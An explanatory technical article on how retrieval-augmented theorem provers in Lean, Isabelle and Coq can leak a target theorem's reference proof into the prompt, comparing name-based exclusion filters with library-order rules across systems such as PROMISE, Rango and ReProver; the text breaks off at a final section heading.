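# Data Leakage in Retrieval-Augmented Theorem Proving: Keeping the Target Proof Out of the Prompt

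## How a prover with retrieval works, and what counts as a leak

Retrieval-augmented theorem proving has a language model write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Before the model attempts a theorem, a search program picks out results that seem relevant from a library of earlier results and adds them to the model's prompt. Researchers usually test such provers on theorems from existing libraries. The theorem under test, called the target theorem, already has a proof, called the reference proof, which is often in the same library that the search program reads. If the reference proof reaches the prompt, the model can copy it. This is a case of data leakage, in which a system under test receives the answers.

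### A proof that a machine checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) are widely used examples. Every step has to follow from earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms, as Lean's introductory textbook explains. A small example comes from Isabelle's *Theory ToyList*, a tutorial file whose main theorem says that reversing a list twice returns the list. In its notation `[]` is the empty list, `x # xs` is the list `xs` with `x` put in front, and `xs @ ys` is two lists joined end to end. Two equations define reversal:

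```
rev []       = []
rev (x # xs) = rev xs @ [x]
```

The theorem and its finished proof are short:

```
theorem rev_rev: "rev (rev xs) = xs"
  apply (induct_tac xs)
  apply (auto)
  done
```

The two `apply` lines are tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. Between tactics the proof assistant keeps a proof state: the goals still to be proved, with the assumptions available for each. Here the state begins with one goal, the theorem itself. The tactic `induct_tac xs` starts an induction and leaves two goals, the claim for the empty list and the claim for `a # list`, where the proof may now assume `rev (rev list) = list`. The tactic `auto` simplifies both. The empty list is plain computation. The other goal becomes

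```
rev (rev list @ [a]) = a # list
```

and there `auto` gets stuck, unless the library already holds a lemma named `rev_app`, which says that `rev (xs @ ys) = rev ys @ rev xs`. With the lemma, the left side turns into `[a] @ rev (rev list)`, the assumption reduces that to `[a] @ list`, and the goal closes.

The tutorial includes this failure on purpose. It abandons the first attempt, proves `rev_app` (which needs two smaller lemmas of its own), and then returns to the main theorem. Finding the lemma was most of the work, but the finished proof does not mention `rev_app` because the tutorial has marked it as a rule that `auto` applies by default.

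Tactics build a proof object, and the kernel, a small trusted part of the proof assistant, checks whether that object proves the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that tactics can therefore be arbitrarily complicated programs that nobody needs to trust. The same holds for a language model that writes tactics, which is a large part of the appeal of combining language models with proof assistants.

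### From goal to checked proof

Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) built ReProver, which they describe in *LeanDojo* as the first retrieval-augmented language model for formal proving. ReProver uses the current proof state as its query and converts it into a vector. It has already done the same for every candidate premise, which is an earlier statement or definition that a new proof may cite. It ranks the premises by cosine similarity (how nearly their vectors point in the same direction as the query's), joins the top 100 to the proof state, and cuts the result to a fixed length. From this text, the model generates several candidates for the next tactic. Lean runs them, and each success yields a new proof state. The process repeats until no goals remain or ten minutes have passed.

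Their worked example is a proof that the greatest common divisor of *n* and *n* is *n*. At one point the goal contains the remainder of *n* divided by *n*, and the library has a theorem, `mod_self`, that this remainder is zero. A model without retrieval has to recall the theorem's name from training, while a model with retrieval can copy it from the prompt and write `rewrite mod_self`.

Later systems vary every part of the loop. The retrievers that *LeanSearch v2* (2026) compares take different queries. Some use an English rewording of the goal, one uses the formal proof state at the first error, and others use the full statement of the theorem with an informal description. Querying with the full statement matters for leakage because the library entry that most resembles the target's statement is the target's own entry, and a better retriever will find it more reliably.

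Step-by-step provers generate one tactic at a time, while whole-proof provers write the entire proof at once. *Lean Finder* (2025) attaches the same retriever to provers of both kinds. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the prover calls a search tool between attempts. Each new attempt draws on the previous attempt, Lean's error message, fresh search results and, optionally, a memory of what has failed. Such a prover may query the library many times for one theorem, so a filter against leaks has to work on every call.

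The usual measure of success is the solve rate, the share of target theorems for which the prover finds a proof that the kernel accepts.

### Statements and worked proofs

A prover can retrieve premises or proofs. Premise retrieval supplies only statements, so the prompt includes the name and statement of `rev_app` but not its proof. Proof retrieval supplies exemplars, which are full or partial proofs for the model to follow.

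Worked proofs give a prover far more of the answer than lemma statements do. *Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) compared the two within one Coq prover on 500 theorems. The prover solved 30.0% with both, 29.0% without the lemma statements and 20.4% without the proofs. The comparison slightly favors proofs, because they had twice as much room in the prompt and also name the lemmas they use, but the gap is still large.

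None of that gain has to be leakage, since a person stuck on a theorem would also look at neighboring proofs. But retrieval can also return the entire reference proof. With premise retrieval, the simplest accident is self-reference, where the target's own statement appears among the premises. This helps only if the prover can cite it.

Exemplars also come in several forms. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts theorem statements and complete proofs in the prompt. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a prover in which a language model reads each existing proof and writes a plan of it in ordinary language, and the system searches by plan. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) stores intermediate goals with the commands that remained to be run. One proof can therefore have several records in a retrieval corpus (the collection the retriever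 searches), and deleting one leaves the others in place.

Ye and colleagues offer partial evidence on how often models simply copy a retrieved proof. With eight retrieved proofs in the prompt, their model solved 351 theorem instances, counted over three runs, that it had not solved zero-shot (with no exemplars). The new proof reproduced one of the displayed proofs word for word in 29 of these instances and did not in the other 322 (91.7%).

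Some of the 29 could have been produced without a leak, and some of the 322 could still be copies. In the list example, all four results in the tutorial, the main theorem and its three lemmas, have the same proof, which is induction on `xs` followed by `auto`. A model that has seen only the proof of one of the lemmas could reproduce it word for word as a proof of `rev_rev` with no leak. On the other hand, a copy of a reference proof with one variable renamed would not count as word for word.

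### Why the kernel gives no protection

A copied proof is still valid, because the kernel checks only whether a proof object establishes a statement. It has no information about who wrote the proof, when, or what was in the prompt. Lean's reference manual makes the related point that the logic itself gives no technical reason to prefer one proof of a proposition to another.

More checking does not show where a proof came from either. Ye and colleagues ran over 400 re-verifications of their solutions and found no false positives, which is good evidence only that the proofs are correct.

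Proof assistants provide one safeguard against leakage, since a proof cannot cite a theorem that comes later in the file or one from a file that the current file does not import. But the rule does not stop the model from reading a later proof in the prompt and imitating it, and the proof assistant will not detect this.

### Two kinds of leakage, and what the score is for

Retrieval leakage occurs when retrieval gives the model the reference proof, or material that makes that proof trivial to reconstruct, during the test. Training contamination occurs when the model's training data included the target theorem or its proof. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Search-Time Data Contamination* for agents that answer questions by searching the web, where a retrieved page may contain the test question, or a near-duplicate, next to the answer. *Information-Seeking Agents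 in the Wild*, a dissertation on evaluating such agents, also treats pretraining and retrieval as separate channels for leaked benchmarks.

Leakage through retrieval and exposure in pretraining call for different remedies. An experimenter can delete a proof from the retrieval corpus but cannot easily delete it from a trained model. In *RMA* (2026), a paper on agents for research mathematics, a human reviewer rejected any web source that contained or pointed to a known solution of the problem under test. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out pretraining exposure for research problems with published solutions. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 without retrieval, they also warned that many of the test proofs had been public before its training data ended.

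Both kinds of leak matter because the solve rate on old theorems is useful as an estimate of the solve rate on theorems that have no proof yet. Hardly anyone needs a prover for a theorem whose proof is already in the library.

Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, try to measure the latter directly. They search 78 Lean projects for the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and test provers on 1,000 of the gaps. Most of these should have no reference proof to retrieve, but the sample is probably not perfectly clean. Teaching materials supply 216 of the tasks and benchmark collections another 48, and solutions to such problems may well exist elsewhere.

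Most evaluations use theorems with known proofs, so they have to hide some material to imitate proving a theorem that has no known proof. One way to test whether a piece of retrieved text is a leak is to ask whether the prover would have had it if the target theorem had been new.

### Six entries in one corpus

The list theorem is small enough to apply this test entry by entry. Let the target be `rev_rev`, and let the corpus combine the Isabelle tutorial with some entries from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.List.Basic* displays them. (Mathlib's name for the target is `reverse_reverse`.)

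| Entry | What it holds | Available if the target were new? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The target with its reference proof | No |
| (b) | The earlier lemma `rev_app`, which the proof needs | Yes, if someone had already written it |
| (c) | A later corollary, `l @ [a] = rev (a # rev l)`, whose proof cites the target | No |
| (d) | The same claim under another name, `reverse_involutive` | No, if its proof rests on the target |
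| (e) | The proof state after the induction, stored with the remaining step, `auto` | No |
| (f) | A hint: "use `rev_app`" | The lemma perhaps, the advice no |

Entry (a) is the plain case, though it can do harm even without its proof. The tutorial marks `rev_rev` as a simplification rule, as it does the theorem's lemmas. If the theorem is already loaded in the session, `auto` alone would close the goal by using the theorem to prove itself, without the proof ever mentioning it by name.

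Entry (b) is legitimate material, and a filter that removed it would make the test harder than real use. But the tutorial proves `rev_app` only because the proof of the main theorem got stuck without it. For a new theorem, the helper lemma may not exist yet, so a test on library theorems can be too easy even when nothing has leaked in the usual sense.

Entry (c) reveals the target's name, because its proof cites the target. The corollary itself also implies the target. By the definition of reversal, `rev (a # rev l)` equals `rev (rev l) @ [a]`, and by the corollary, the same expression equals `l @ [a]`. Cancelling `[a]` from both leaves the target. This argument is circular, because the corollary was proved from the target, but the kernel would accept it in any session where the corollary is already loaded.

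Entry (d) is a near-duplicate, a theorem that says the same thing as the target up to names or a trivial rewriting. A function is involutive if applying it twice changes nothing, and Mathlib's entire proof of `reverse_involutive` is the name of the target. When Dvořák (2025) asked Mathlib contributors in *Function.Involutive best practices* whether the library should keep both forms of a fact like this, the replies favored keeping both. If somebody had proved the duplicate earlier and independently, a prover could fairly use it, but then the target would not really have been an open theorem.

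Entry (e) is easy to overlook because the stored goals are about lists and reversal and don't contain the name `rev_rev`. But one command finishes the proof from those goals.

Entry (f) is the hardest to judge, because the same text can reach the prompt with or without a leak. A prover could legitimately retrieve `rev_app` by trying induction, getting stuck at the same point as in the tutorial, and searching the library with the stuck goal. If an experimenter instead takes the lemma's name from the reference proof, the prompt may look identical, but the model has been given the result of a search it didn't have to do.

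## Excluding the target theorem by name

The simplest defense against retrieval leakage is to remove everything that carries the target theorem's name. In PROMISE, the Isabelle prover whose database stores intermediate goals, such a filter has to cover several places. Ahn and colleagues tested PROMISE on 223 theorems from the correctness proofs of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The database comes from the same collection of proofs, so it is likely to contain a target's reference proof unless that proof is excluded.

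### What PROMISE retrieves

Ahn and colleagues built their database of 72,749 proof states by replaying existing proofs one command at a time and recording each goal with the commands still to run.

PROMISE then builds a new proof by beam search, which means that it keeps several partial proofs going at once and extends the most promising ones by a command or two. For each partial proof, it looks up stored goals that resemble the current goal. It scores them twice:

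```
structural = (1 - d) + α · min(m, c_max) + β · l
final      = 0.55 · structural + 0.35 · goal + 0.10 · constants
```

In the first line, *d* is the distance between the vectors PROMISE computes for the two goals, *m* is the number of constants (named functions and definitions) they share, up to a cap, and *l* is their overlap in wording. PROMISE then applies the second line to the 30 stored goals with the highest structural scores. In that line, `goal` compares the current goal with the opening goal of the theorem the stored state came from, and `constants` is another measure of shared symbols. PROMISE keeps the top eight.

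The second score can change the order substantially. In one search, a state from the lemma `not_empty_lc` ranked third on structure alone, with 0.43, but its opening goal had little in common with the current one (0.15). Its final score of 0.31 moved it down to fourteenth, and it dropped out. A state from `get_ipc_buffer_words` had a structural score of only 0.34 but a goal similarity of 0.82, and it rose from eighth to third with a final score of 0.48.

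The target's own record would score far higher than either. At the start of a search, the current goal is the target's statement, so its distance to the target's opening state is zero and the structural score is at least 1. If identical goals have a similarity of 1, the final score is at least 0.90, almost twice the third-place score. A retriever like this will find the reference proof nearly every time if it is available.

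PROMISE converts the stored commands into templates that keep the sequence of tactics but leave out the lemma names, and it puts up to five of these templates in the prompt. A template might read `apply (rule <rule lemma>)` followed by `apply simp`. Ahn and colleagues intend the templates to guide the model without encouraging it to copy.

Leaving out lemma names gives little protection when the proof is short. In entry (e) of the list example, the remaining step is `auto`, which contains no lemma name. The model can often fill in the blanks of a longer template too, because PROMISE retrieves lemma names separately and puts them in the same prompt. In Ahn and colleagues' sample prompt, the suggested names include at least two of the three lemmas that the target's reference proof uses.

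The names come from four sources. PROMISE guesses some from the constants in the current goal. It finds others by searching the repository for theorem names and lemma texts that share short runs of characters with its query. It also runs Isabelle's theorem search in the live session and adds definitional lemmas, which state what a constant means, after Isabelle confirms they are available.

### Where the exclusions act

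All of PROMISE's exclusions identify the target theorem by name. Structural retrieval skips the target, and a filter on the retrieved lemma names removes references to it. A final pass over the retrieved material removes any remaining self-references. After the model writes its candidate steps, PROMISE discards any that cite the target.

The list example shows why one filter is not enough. Suppose the target is `rev_rev` and an experimenter deletes only entry (a), the theorem with its full proof. Entry (e), the state after the induction, is still in the database. Induction on `xs` is an obvious first step, and after it the prover's goals are exactly those stored in entry (e). That entry will therefore rank at or near the top, and its template contains `auto`.

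Entry (e) does not contain the string `rev_rev`, so searching for it would find nothing. Each record therefore needs a label naming the theorem it came from, and the filter has to drop every record with the target's label. A ten-command proof may have ten such records. Ahn and colleagues trace retrieved states back to named lemmas in their examples, so PROMISE evidently has these labels.

Deleting both entries still leaves the lemma names. Library names often contain the constants in the lemma's statement, as `rev_rev` does, so PROMISE might guess the name from the goal, or the character search might find it in the repository's text. If the name reaches the prompt as a suggested simplification rule, the model may well try it. A prover with lookup tools can also use a leaked name to find the proof. The Lean agent in *h1* (2026), for example, can look up an identifier and read its source.

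PROMISE could cite the target even if the model doesn't. When the model's candidates are poor, PROMISE makes extra ones by putting retrieved names into standard tactic patterns. It also repairs candidates by replacing doubtful lemma names with retrieved ones. A check on the model's output alone would miss both, so the check has to come after the repairs, as it does in PROMISE. Checking candidates also catches any case where the model remembers the target's name from its training data, which no retrieval filter can prevent.

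### Citing the target in its own proof

Whether a citation of the target does any harm depends on what the proof assistant has loaded when it checks the proof. Suppose that a tester loads the finished Isabelle tutorial and then states `rev (rev xs) = xs` again under a new name. The one-line proof `by (rule rev_rev)` passes. The Lean version looks like this:

```
theorem my_target (l : List α) : l.reverse.reverse = l :=
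  List.reverse_reverse l
```

The kernel accepts it because the library's theorem has a valid proof and states exactly the same thing.

Ye and colleagues give a real example. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, is to prove that a permutation and its inverse have the same cycle type. Mathlib already contains this theorem, and the accepted proof is a single rewrite that cites it. All five open-weight models they tried solved the problem. Nobody had tried to hide the theorem, and a mathematician would have been right to cite it. But if the target had come from Mathlib itself, the same proof would have been no evidence of proving ability.

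*AIProver* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into Lean, notes that Lean rejects a file that declares a name it has already imported. A tester who imports all of Mathlib therefore has to rename the target, which leaves the original available under its old name. The theorems that *AIProver* extracts from Mathlib keep their names, and every extracted file has to pass Lean's checks. If a theorem keeps its full name, including the namespace, passing those checks means that the original was not imported.

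A more dependable method is to check the proof in an environment where the target does not exist yet. PROMISE puts each target in its own temporary theory (an Isabelle file), on top of a freshly built session that contains the target's dependencies. It accepts a proof only if both the session and the theory build without errors.

Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024) had already isolated seL4 lemmas in much the same way in *Selene*. To test the lemma `strengthen_Not`, they copied everything before it in its file into a new file, built that file with its dependencies, and put the lemma alone in a separate session. They did this for speed, because checking a proof this way takes about a third as long as rebuilding everything. But this setup also stops a proof from citing the target or anything after it in the file. Cutting the file just before the theorem has the same effect in Lean and Coq, which also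 process a file from top to bottom.

Isolation also catches self-references that a search for names misses. For example, `auto` can prove `rev_rev` by applying `rev_rev` itself as a simplification rule, without the proof naming it. In an isolated theory, that rule does not exist yet.

Search tactics cause a similar problem in Lean. The tactic `exact?` searches the loaded library for a theorem that closes the current goal, so a candidate proof that consists of `exact?` can find the target without naming any theorem. The prompt in *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational and applied mathematics, forbids `exact?`, `apply?`, `library_search` and several related commands. But a model can ignore an instruction in a prompt, so testers who rely on such a ban should also have a program reject these commands.

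When the target is missing from the session, a candidate that cites it produces an error, so PROMISE's filter on candidates saves checking time but should not change which proofs count. The filter on stored states matters more, because isolation does not affect the model's input, and a copied reference proof still passes in the isolated theory.

Ye and colleagues separate reading from citing in the opposite way. Their 5,546 retrievable proofs never enter the Lean environment, and the prompt presents each one as an `example`, Lean's keyword for an unnamed theorem. The model can imitate these proofs but cannot cite them. Whether it can copy them depends entirely on how well the experimenters separated the library from the test theorems.

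### Names that a string match misses

Filtering by name works best when each theorem has exactly one name, but library theorems often have several. Lean's theorem about reversing a list twice has the full name `List.reverse_reverse`, but inside the `List` namespace, or after `open List`, a proof can call it `reverse_reverse`. Isabelle likewise accepts both `rev_rev` and `ToyList.rev_rev`. A filter that looks for an exact match with only one form will miss the other.

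If the benchmark has renamed the theorem, the filter may find nothing. The permutation problem is `brualdi_ch14_33` in CombiBench and `Equiv.Perm.cycleType_inv` in Mathlib. Theorems are also renamed within a library, and Mathlib's maintainers often keep the old name as an alias for a while so that existing proofs continue to work.

Some names are not written in the source files as declarations. When someone defines a constant `f` in Isabelle, Isabelle creates a lemma `f_def` that states the definition. PROMISE can't collect these names by reading the files, so it adds `_def` to the constants in the goal and checks in Isabelle which of the resulting lemmas exist. Similarly, Mathlib's `to_additive` attribute takes a theorem about multiplication and generates the corresponding theorem about addition under a new name. If the target is the theorem about addition, its proof appears in the source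 only under the name of the theorem about multiplication. Isabelle also allows lemmas with no name, and `auto` can use these if their author has marked them as simplification rules.

Matching on part of a name catches more leaks, but it also removes unrelated lemmas whose names begin the same way. PROMISE seems to compare whole names in structural retrieval, because its top result for the target `akernel_invs` was the lemma `akernel_invs_det_ext`.

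It would be more reliable to use the proof assistant to resolve each name. Once Lean has processed a proof, the proof object refers to theorems by their full names, including most of those that a tactic applied silently. Ye and colleagues already use a Lean command that follows these references recursively to list the axioms a proof depends on. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* builds its retrieval system on a graph of references between Mathlib declarations. The same kind of search could show whether a submitted proof depends on the target's original declaration, whatever name the model used for it. The tester would still have to know which declaration that is, so the method handles aliases and short forms but not an unrecognized duplicate.

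### Exclusions in other provers

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 a similar lemma from the seL4 proofs. They split the files at blank lines and, for each target, retrieved the piece whose keywords best matched the target's statement. They left the target's reference proof out of the search. With this help, GPT-4 proved 47.5% of the lemmas with one-line reference proofs, up from 41.7%, and 14.4% of those with two to six lines, up from 7.7%.

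Splitting files at blank lines can recreate the problem in entry (e). If a proof contains a blank line, the part after it becomes a separate piece that does not include the theorem's name. Removing pieces by name would leave that part in the corpus.

Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, looked for the proof itself in the prompts instead of the theorem's name. They gave six models 100 Coq theorems without retrieval, but each prompt contained the source file up to the target, which could include the proof of another test theorem. They replaced any theorem whose prompt exposed its own reference proof or another test theorem's. Before fixing the experiment's settings, they audited every final prompt and would have stopped if any contained a reference proof.

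Searching the prompt for the target proof catches a copy under any name, which a name filter can't do. But a literal search misses a copy with a renamed variable and raises false alarms on short proofs. In the list tutorial, it would flag the main theorem's prompt merely for containing the lemmas, whose proofs are identical to the theorem's.

Some provers and benchmarks don't need to exclude the target by name because they select material by its position, which excludes the target automatically. Rango, the Coq prover of Thompson and colleagues, searches only proofs and lemmas from earlier in the current file or from the files it depends on. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* places a similar limit on its prover, explicitly to avoid leakage. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark of software-verification theorems in Lean, shows the model the current file up to but not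 including the target.

### PROMISE's results

Ahn and colleagues compared PROMISE with Selene's method and with Rango. Selene's original code is not public and Rango works only with Coq, so they wrote their own Isabelle versions of both. The levels in the table come from Selene, where reference proofs are one line long for P1 lemmas, two to six lines for P2, and seven to twenty for P3. Each cell gives the number of theorems solved.

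| Model | Method | P1 (of 100) | P2 (of 100) | P3 (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Selene, five attempts | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| | Rango | 57 | 21 | 3 |
| | PROMISE | 77 | 36 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Selene, five attempts | 42 | 14 | – |
| | Rango | 35 | 14 | – |
| | PROMISE | 85 | 40 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Selene, five attempts | 54 | 23 | – |
| | Rango | 47 | 35 | – |
| | PROMISE | 69 | 33 | – |

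PROMISE did best everywhere except on P2 with GPT-4.1, where Rango solved two more theorems. Extra attempts don't fully explain PROMISE's lead over Selene. PROMISE queries the model about 30 times per theorem, but Selene's method still solved only 40, 5 and 3 theorems at the three levels when it had 30 attempts with the Qwen model. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for judging what current provers can do.

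The filters make it unlikely that PROMISE often copied a target's own stored proof. But Ahn and colleagues report no run without the filters, so it is unclear how often they removed anything or how much higher the score would have been without them. They also do not describe restricting the database to theorems that come before the target, so it may still have contained proofs that build on the target.

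PROMISE's scores also vary less from model to model than those of the other two methods. They range from 51.0% to 62.5% over P1 and P2 together. Ahn and colleagues take this as a sign that their retrieval works well with any model. That may be right, but leakage would also keep the scores stable, because a weak model can copy a proof about as well as a strong one. The stability therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

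Ahn and colleagues also do not say whether they applied the same exclusions to the other two methods. This probably makes little difference for Selene, since they list five fixed example proofs in its configuration and do not mention retrieval. For Rango, a difference in exclusions could favor either method. If the Isabelle version kept the original's limit to earlier proofs, PROMISE had a larger pool, and some of its lead may come from later proofs that Rango could not retrieve. If the Isabelle version dropped that limit and did not filter by name, Rango may have retrieved some of the reference proofs, in which case PROMISE's real lead would be larger than the one in the table.

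## Retrieving only what came before the theorem

A filter can exclude items by their position in the library instead of searching for the target's name. Lean, Isabelle and Coq already let a proof cite only what comes earlier in its own file or in a file its file imports. Under the order rule, a prover may retrieve only what the proof could cite.

### The rule applied to the six entries

For a theorem or definition *x*, let file(*x*) be the file that contains it and pos(*x*) its position there. Let imports(*F*) be every file that *F* imports, directly or through other files. When the target is *t*, the retriever may return an item *p* only if

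```
file(p) = file(t) and pos(p) < pos(t)
or
file(p) is in imports(file(t))
```

A piece of a proof, such as a stored proof state, takes the position of the theorem it belongs to.

In the list example, the target is `rev_rev`. Entry (a), the theorem with its reference proof, fails because its position equals the target's and the rule requires a smaller one. Entry (e), the proof state after the induction, comes from the same proof and fails for the same reason, even though its text doesn't contain the name `rev_rev`. Entry (c), the corollary, also fails because it cites the target, so it must come later in the file or in another file that imports this one.

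The argument for entry (c) applies to everything that depends on the target, however long the chain of citations. Each citation points to something earlier, so the target comes before anything built on it. None of those items can also come before the target, because files cannot import each other in a circle. The filter therefore also removes entry (d), whose whole proof is the target's name, and any alias that maintainers keep for the target. The filter needs the target's position but does not match any names.

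The helper lemma in entry (b) stays available. An experimenter writes the hint in entry (f) directly into the prompt, so a rule about retrieval does not affect it.

Yang and colleagues apply the rule to premises in Lean. In their example about greatest common divisors, a prover working on `gcd_self` can retrieve `gcd_zero_left`, from earlier in the same file, and `mod_self`, from an imported file. A prover working on `gcd_zero_left` cannot retrieve `gcd_self`. Their library has 130,262 premises (the paper's introduction gives 128,000), and on average 33,160 of them are accessible to a theorem.

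Yang and colleagues introduced the limit mainly to make the retriever's task easier. With the limit, the top ten results contained on average 38.4% of the premises used in the next step of the human proof, compared with 36.2% when the retriever searched the whole library. For a simple keyword search, the share of those premises found in the first result rose from 1.9% to 6.7%. One likely reason is that, without the limit, the target theorem's own statement is often the best match for the opening goal, but it is never a correct premise. The limit cannot remove a correct premise, because Lean allowed the reference proof to use only what came before the theorem.

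### Older provers that followed the library

The rule is older than provers based on language models. Earlier systems passed library facts to automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof on their own, usually in a simpler logic. These provers run much more slowly when given thousands of facts, so researchers trained other programs to choose the useful ones. Researchers often tested these selection programs by going through a library from beginning to end.

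In *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods*, Alama, Heskes and colleagues (2011) built the benchmark MPTP2078 from 2,078 theorems in the library of the proof assistant Mizar. In its "chainy" version, each problem comes with everything earlier in the library, 1,976.5 premises on average. The learning program could learn from the proofs of all previous problems but not from the current one, which required 2,078 rounds of training. When it picked the 60 most promising premises, the automated prover Vampire solved 795 problems within ten seconds each, up from 548 with all the earlier premises.

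Solve rates in such a test depend on where in the library the theorems come from. With 60 premises and ten seconds per problem, Vampire solved about 60% of the first 1,000 problems but 38% of the whole set. Later problems have more premises to choose from, and they are also harder even when the prover is given exactly the right ones.

Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, did the same with 14,185 theorems from Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, and the library it builds on. For each theorem, their program ranked the earlier theorems before learning from the new theorem's proof. The system proved 39% of the theorems within 30 seconds on 14 processors. This procedure restricts both training and retrieval to what came before each theorem. It doesn't work for a pretrained language model, because the model's training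 data may already include the whole library.

Kaliszyk and Urban also had a small ordering error in an experiment that gave the provers only the premises recorded for each theorem's existing proof. An export error gave about 60 early theorems circular dependencies, so their recorded premises led back to the theorems themselves. An error of this size is easy to miss without a second run. With the error, the provers solved 6,161 theorems in 600 seconds each, more than the 6,142 they solved in the corrected run with 900 seconds.

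*DeepMath* (2016) uses the same chronological order for 57,917 Mizar theorems. *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) instead randomly splits the 1,469 MPTP2078 theorems for which the researchers had found proofs into training and test sets. The model could therefore learn from proofs that come later than a test theorem, including proofs that cite that theorem.

*Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4* (2015) contrasts two ways to decide which facts come "earlier". The first uses a single loading order and allows everything loaded before the current file. The second uses dependencies and, like Yang and colleagues' rule, allows facts from earlier in the file and from files it depends on. The first rule allows more unrelated material, but both exclude anything that depends on the target theorem.

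Tools for live sessions can suggest only facts that the session has loaded, so they mostly avoid retrieving facts that come after the theorem. The exception is saved training data. For example, MaSh, a program that ranks facts for Isabelle users, saves what it learns, and the data remains after Isabelle shuts down, according to *PaMpeR* (2018). A tester who replays a library with such a tool should clear the saved data first, because the tool may already have learned from the target's proof.

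### How much earlier proofs help

The order rule matters more when a prover retrieves whole proofs, as Rango does. Thompson and colleagues fill Rango's proof bank according to the rule, using only proofs from the same Coq project. At every step, Rango compares the current proof state *s* with each state in each stored proof *P*, and scores the proof by its best match:

```
relevance(P) = max over states s_i in P of similarity(s, s_i)
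```

The similarity measure compares the identifiers in the two states and gives less weight to common ones. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters takes the highest-ranked proofs and lemmas as input and generates the next tactic. If Coq rejects the tactic, Rango restarts the proof, and it keeps trying for up to ten minutes.

One Rango example comes from CompCert, a verified C compiler. The target, `memval_inject_compose`, is the theorem that two relations between values in memory can be chained together. Rango retrieved `val_inject_compose`, a similar theorem about ordinary values from another file. Its proof does not work for the target, but Rango's opening steps resemble it. Rango later retrieved a proof that comes before the target in the same file and ends by applying the lemma `val_inject_incr`. Rango ended its own proof the same way, with `val_inject_compose` in place of that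 lemma. Everything Rango used was available before the target, and it still had to combine what it retrieved.

Such help accounts for about a third of Rango's successes. In the 500-theorem test mentioned earlier, removing the retrieved proofs cut its solve rate from 30.0% to 20.4%, and removing the lemma statements as well cut it to 18.6%. Thompson and colleagues trained a separate model for each version, so the drop does not come from giving a model an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

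The choice of proofs to retrieve also matters. Over the whole benchmark of 10,396 theorems, Rango solved 32.0% with its usual search and 22.0% when it used a general-purpose neural network for code to compare proof states. In *RocqStar*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) compared 1.86 million pairs of theorems from one Coq project and found only a weak link between how similar two statements are and how similar their proofs are (a correlation of −0.154 between statement similarity and proof distance). They instead trained a retriever to predict which theorems have similar proofs, which raised GPT-4o's solve rate on theorems with medium-length proofs from 18% to 25%. However, they describe the retriever's pool as the theorems in the target's file and don't mention restricting it to earlier ones. If the pool included later theorems, some of their proofs may have cited the target.

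Much of the useful material is close to the target. A version of Rango that saw only the lines just before the theorem solved 31.3% of the benchmark, almost as much as the full system. Alternating between the two methods solved 33.5%.

Earlier proofs can also help without a language model. Tactician, another Coq prover, finds earlier proof states similar to the current one and applies the tactics people used there. It solved 24.8% of the benchmark.

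Thompson and colleagues also tested whether retrieval can replace training on the project. They trained each version twice, once only on projects outside the test and once on files chosen at random from all projects, including the test projects. The table gives solve rates on another sample of 500 theorems, none of which came from a training file.

| Version of Rango | Trained on other projects | Trained on a random selection of files |
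|---|---|---|
| Full system | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| Without lemma statements | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Without proofs | 22.2% | 28.0% |
| Without retrieval | 17.8% | 25.4% |

Training on files from the same projects adds 7.6 points to the 17.8% baseline, while retrieval adds 14.2. Using both gives 36.8%, so their gains partly overlap, but each still helps when added to the other. The comparison probably favors training, because the training files were selected at random, without regard to the library's order. Some of them may import the test theorem's file and cite the theorem, while the proof bank contains nothing that comes after the theorem.

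All 12 projects in the benchmark are older than the cutoff for the base model's training data, so the model may have seen their proofs. Thompson and colleagues therefore added two projects that first appeared on GitHub after the cutoff. Rango solved 352 of their 1,171 theorems (30.1%), close to its rate on the older projects. But it solved 6% more theorems than Tactician on the new projects, compared with 29% more on the older ones. Tactician solved two more theorems than Rango on one of the new projects. It also did better in Kozyrev and colleagues' test on 300 theorems from another project, where it solved 29% and Rango solved 25%.

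Training contamination could explain why Rango's lead over Tactician is smaller on the two new projects, since Tactician has no pretrained model that could have memorized the older ones. But Rango's solve rate on the older projects ranges from 13.2% to 83.4%, so two new projects are too few to separate contamination from ordinary differences between projects.

Comparing the provers' proofs with the human ones gives some evidence about copying. On 1,252 theorems that Rango, Tactician and a third prover, Proverbot9001, all solved, the median edit distance from the human proof was 23 single-character changes for Rango, 37 for Tactician and 48 for Proverbot9001. Rango's proofs are therefore closest to the human ones, but typically not identical. Rango could produce such proofs by imitating the style of neighboring proofs or by partly memorizing the originals. These proofs have a median length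 of only four tactics, so even an exact match would often be weak evidence of a leak.

Adding retrieved proofs raised Rango's solve rate by about ten percentage points, even though the order rule kept the reference proof out of the bank. A similar gain in another prover is therefore not, by itself, evidence of leakage. Some of Rango's gain may still come from earlier theorems that are nearly the same as the target, and the ablation does not measure their effect separately.

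### When one test theorem's proof is in another's prompt

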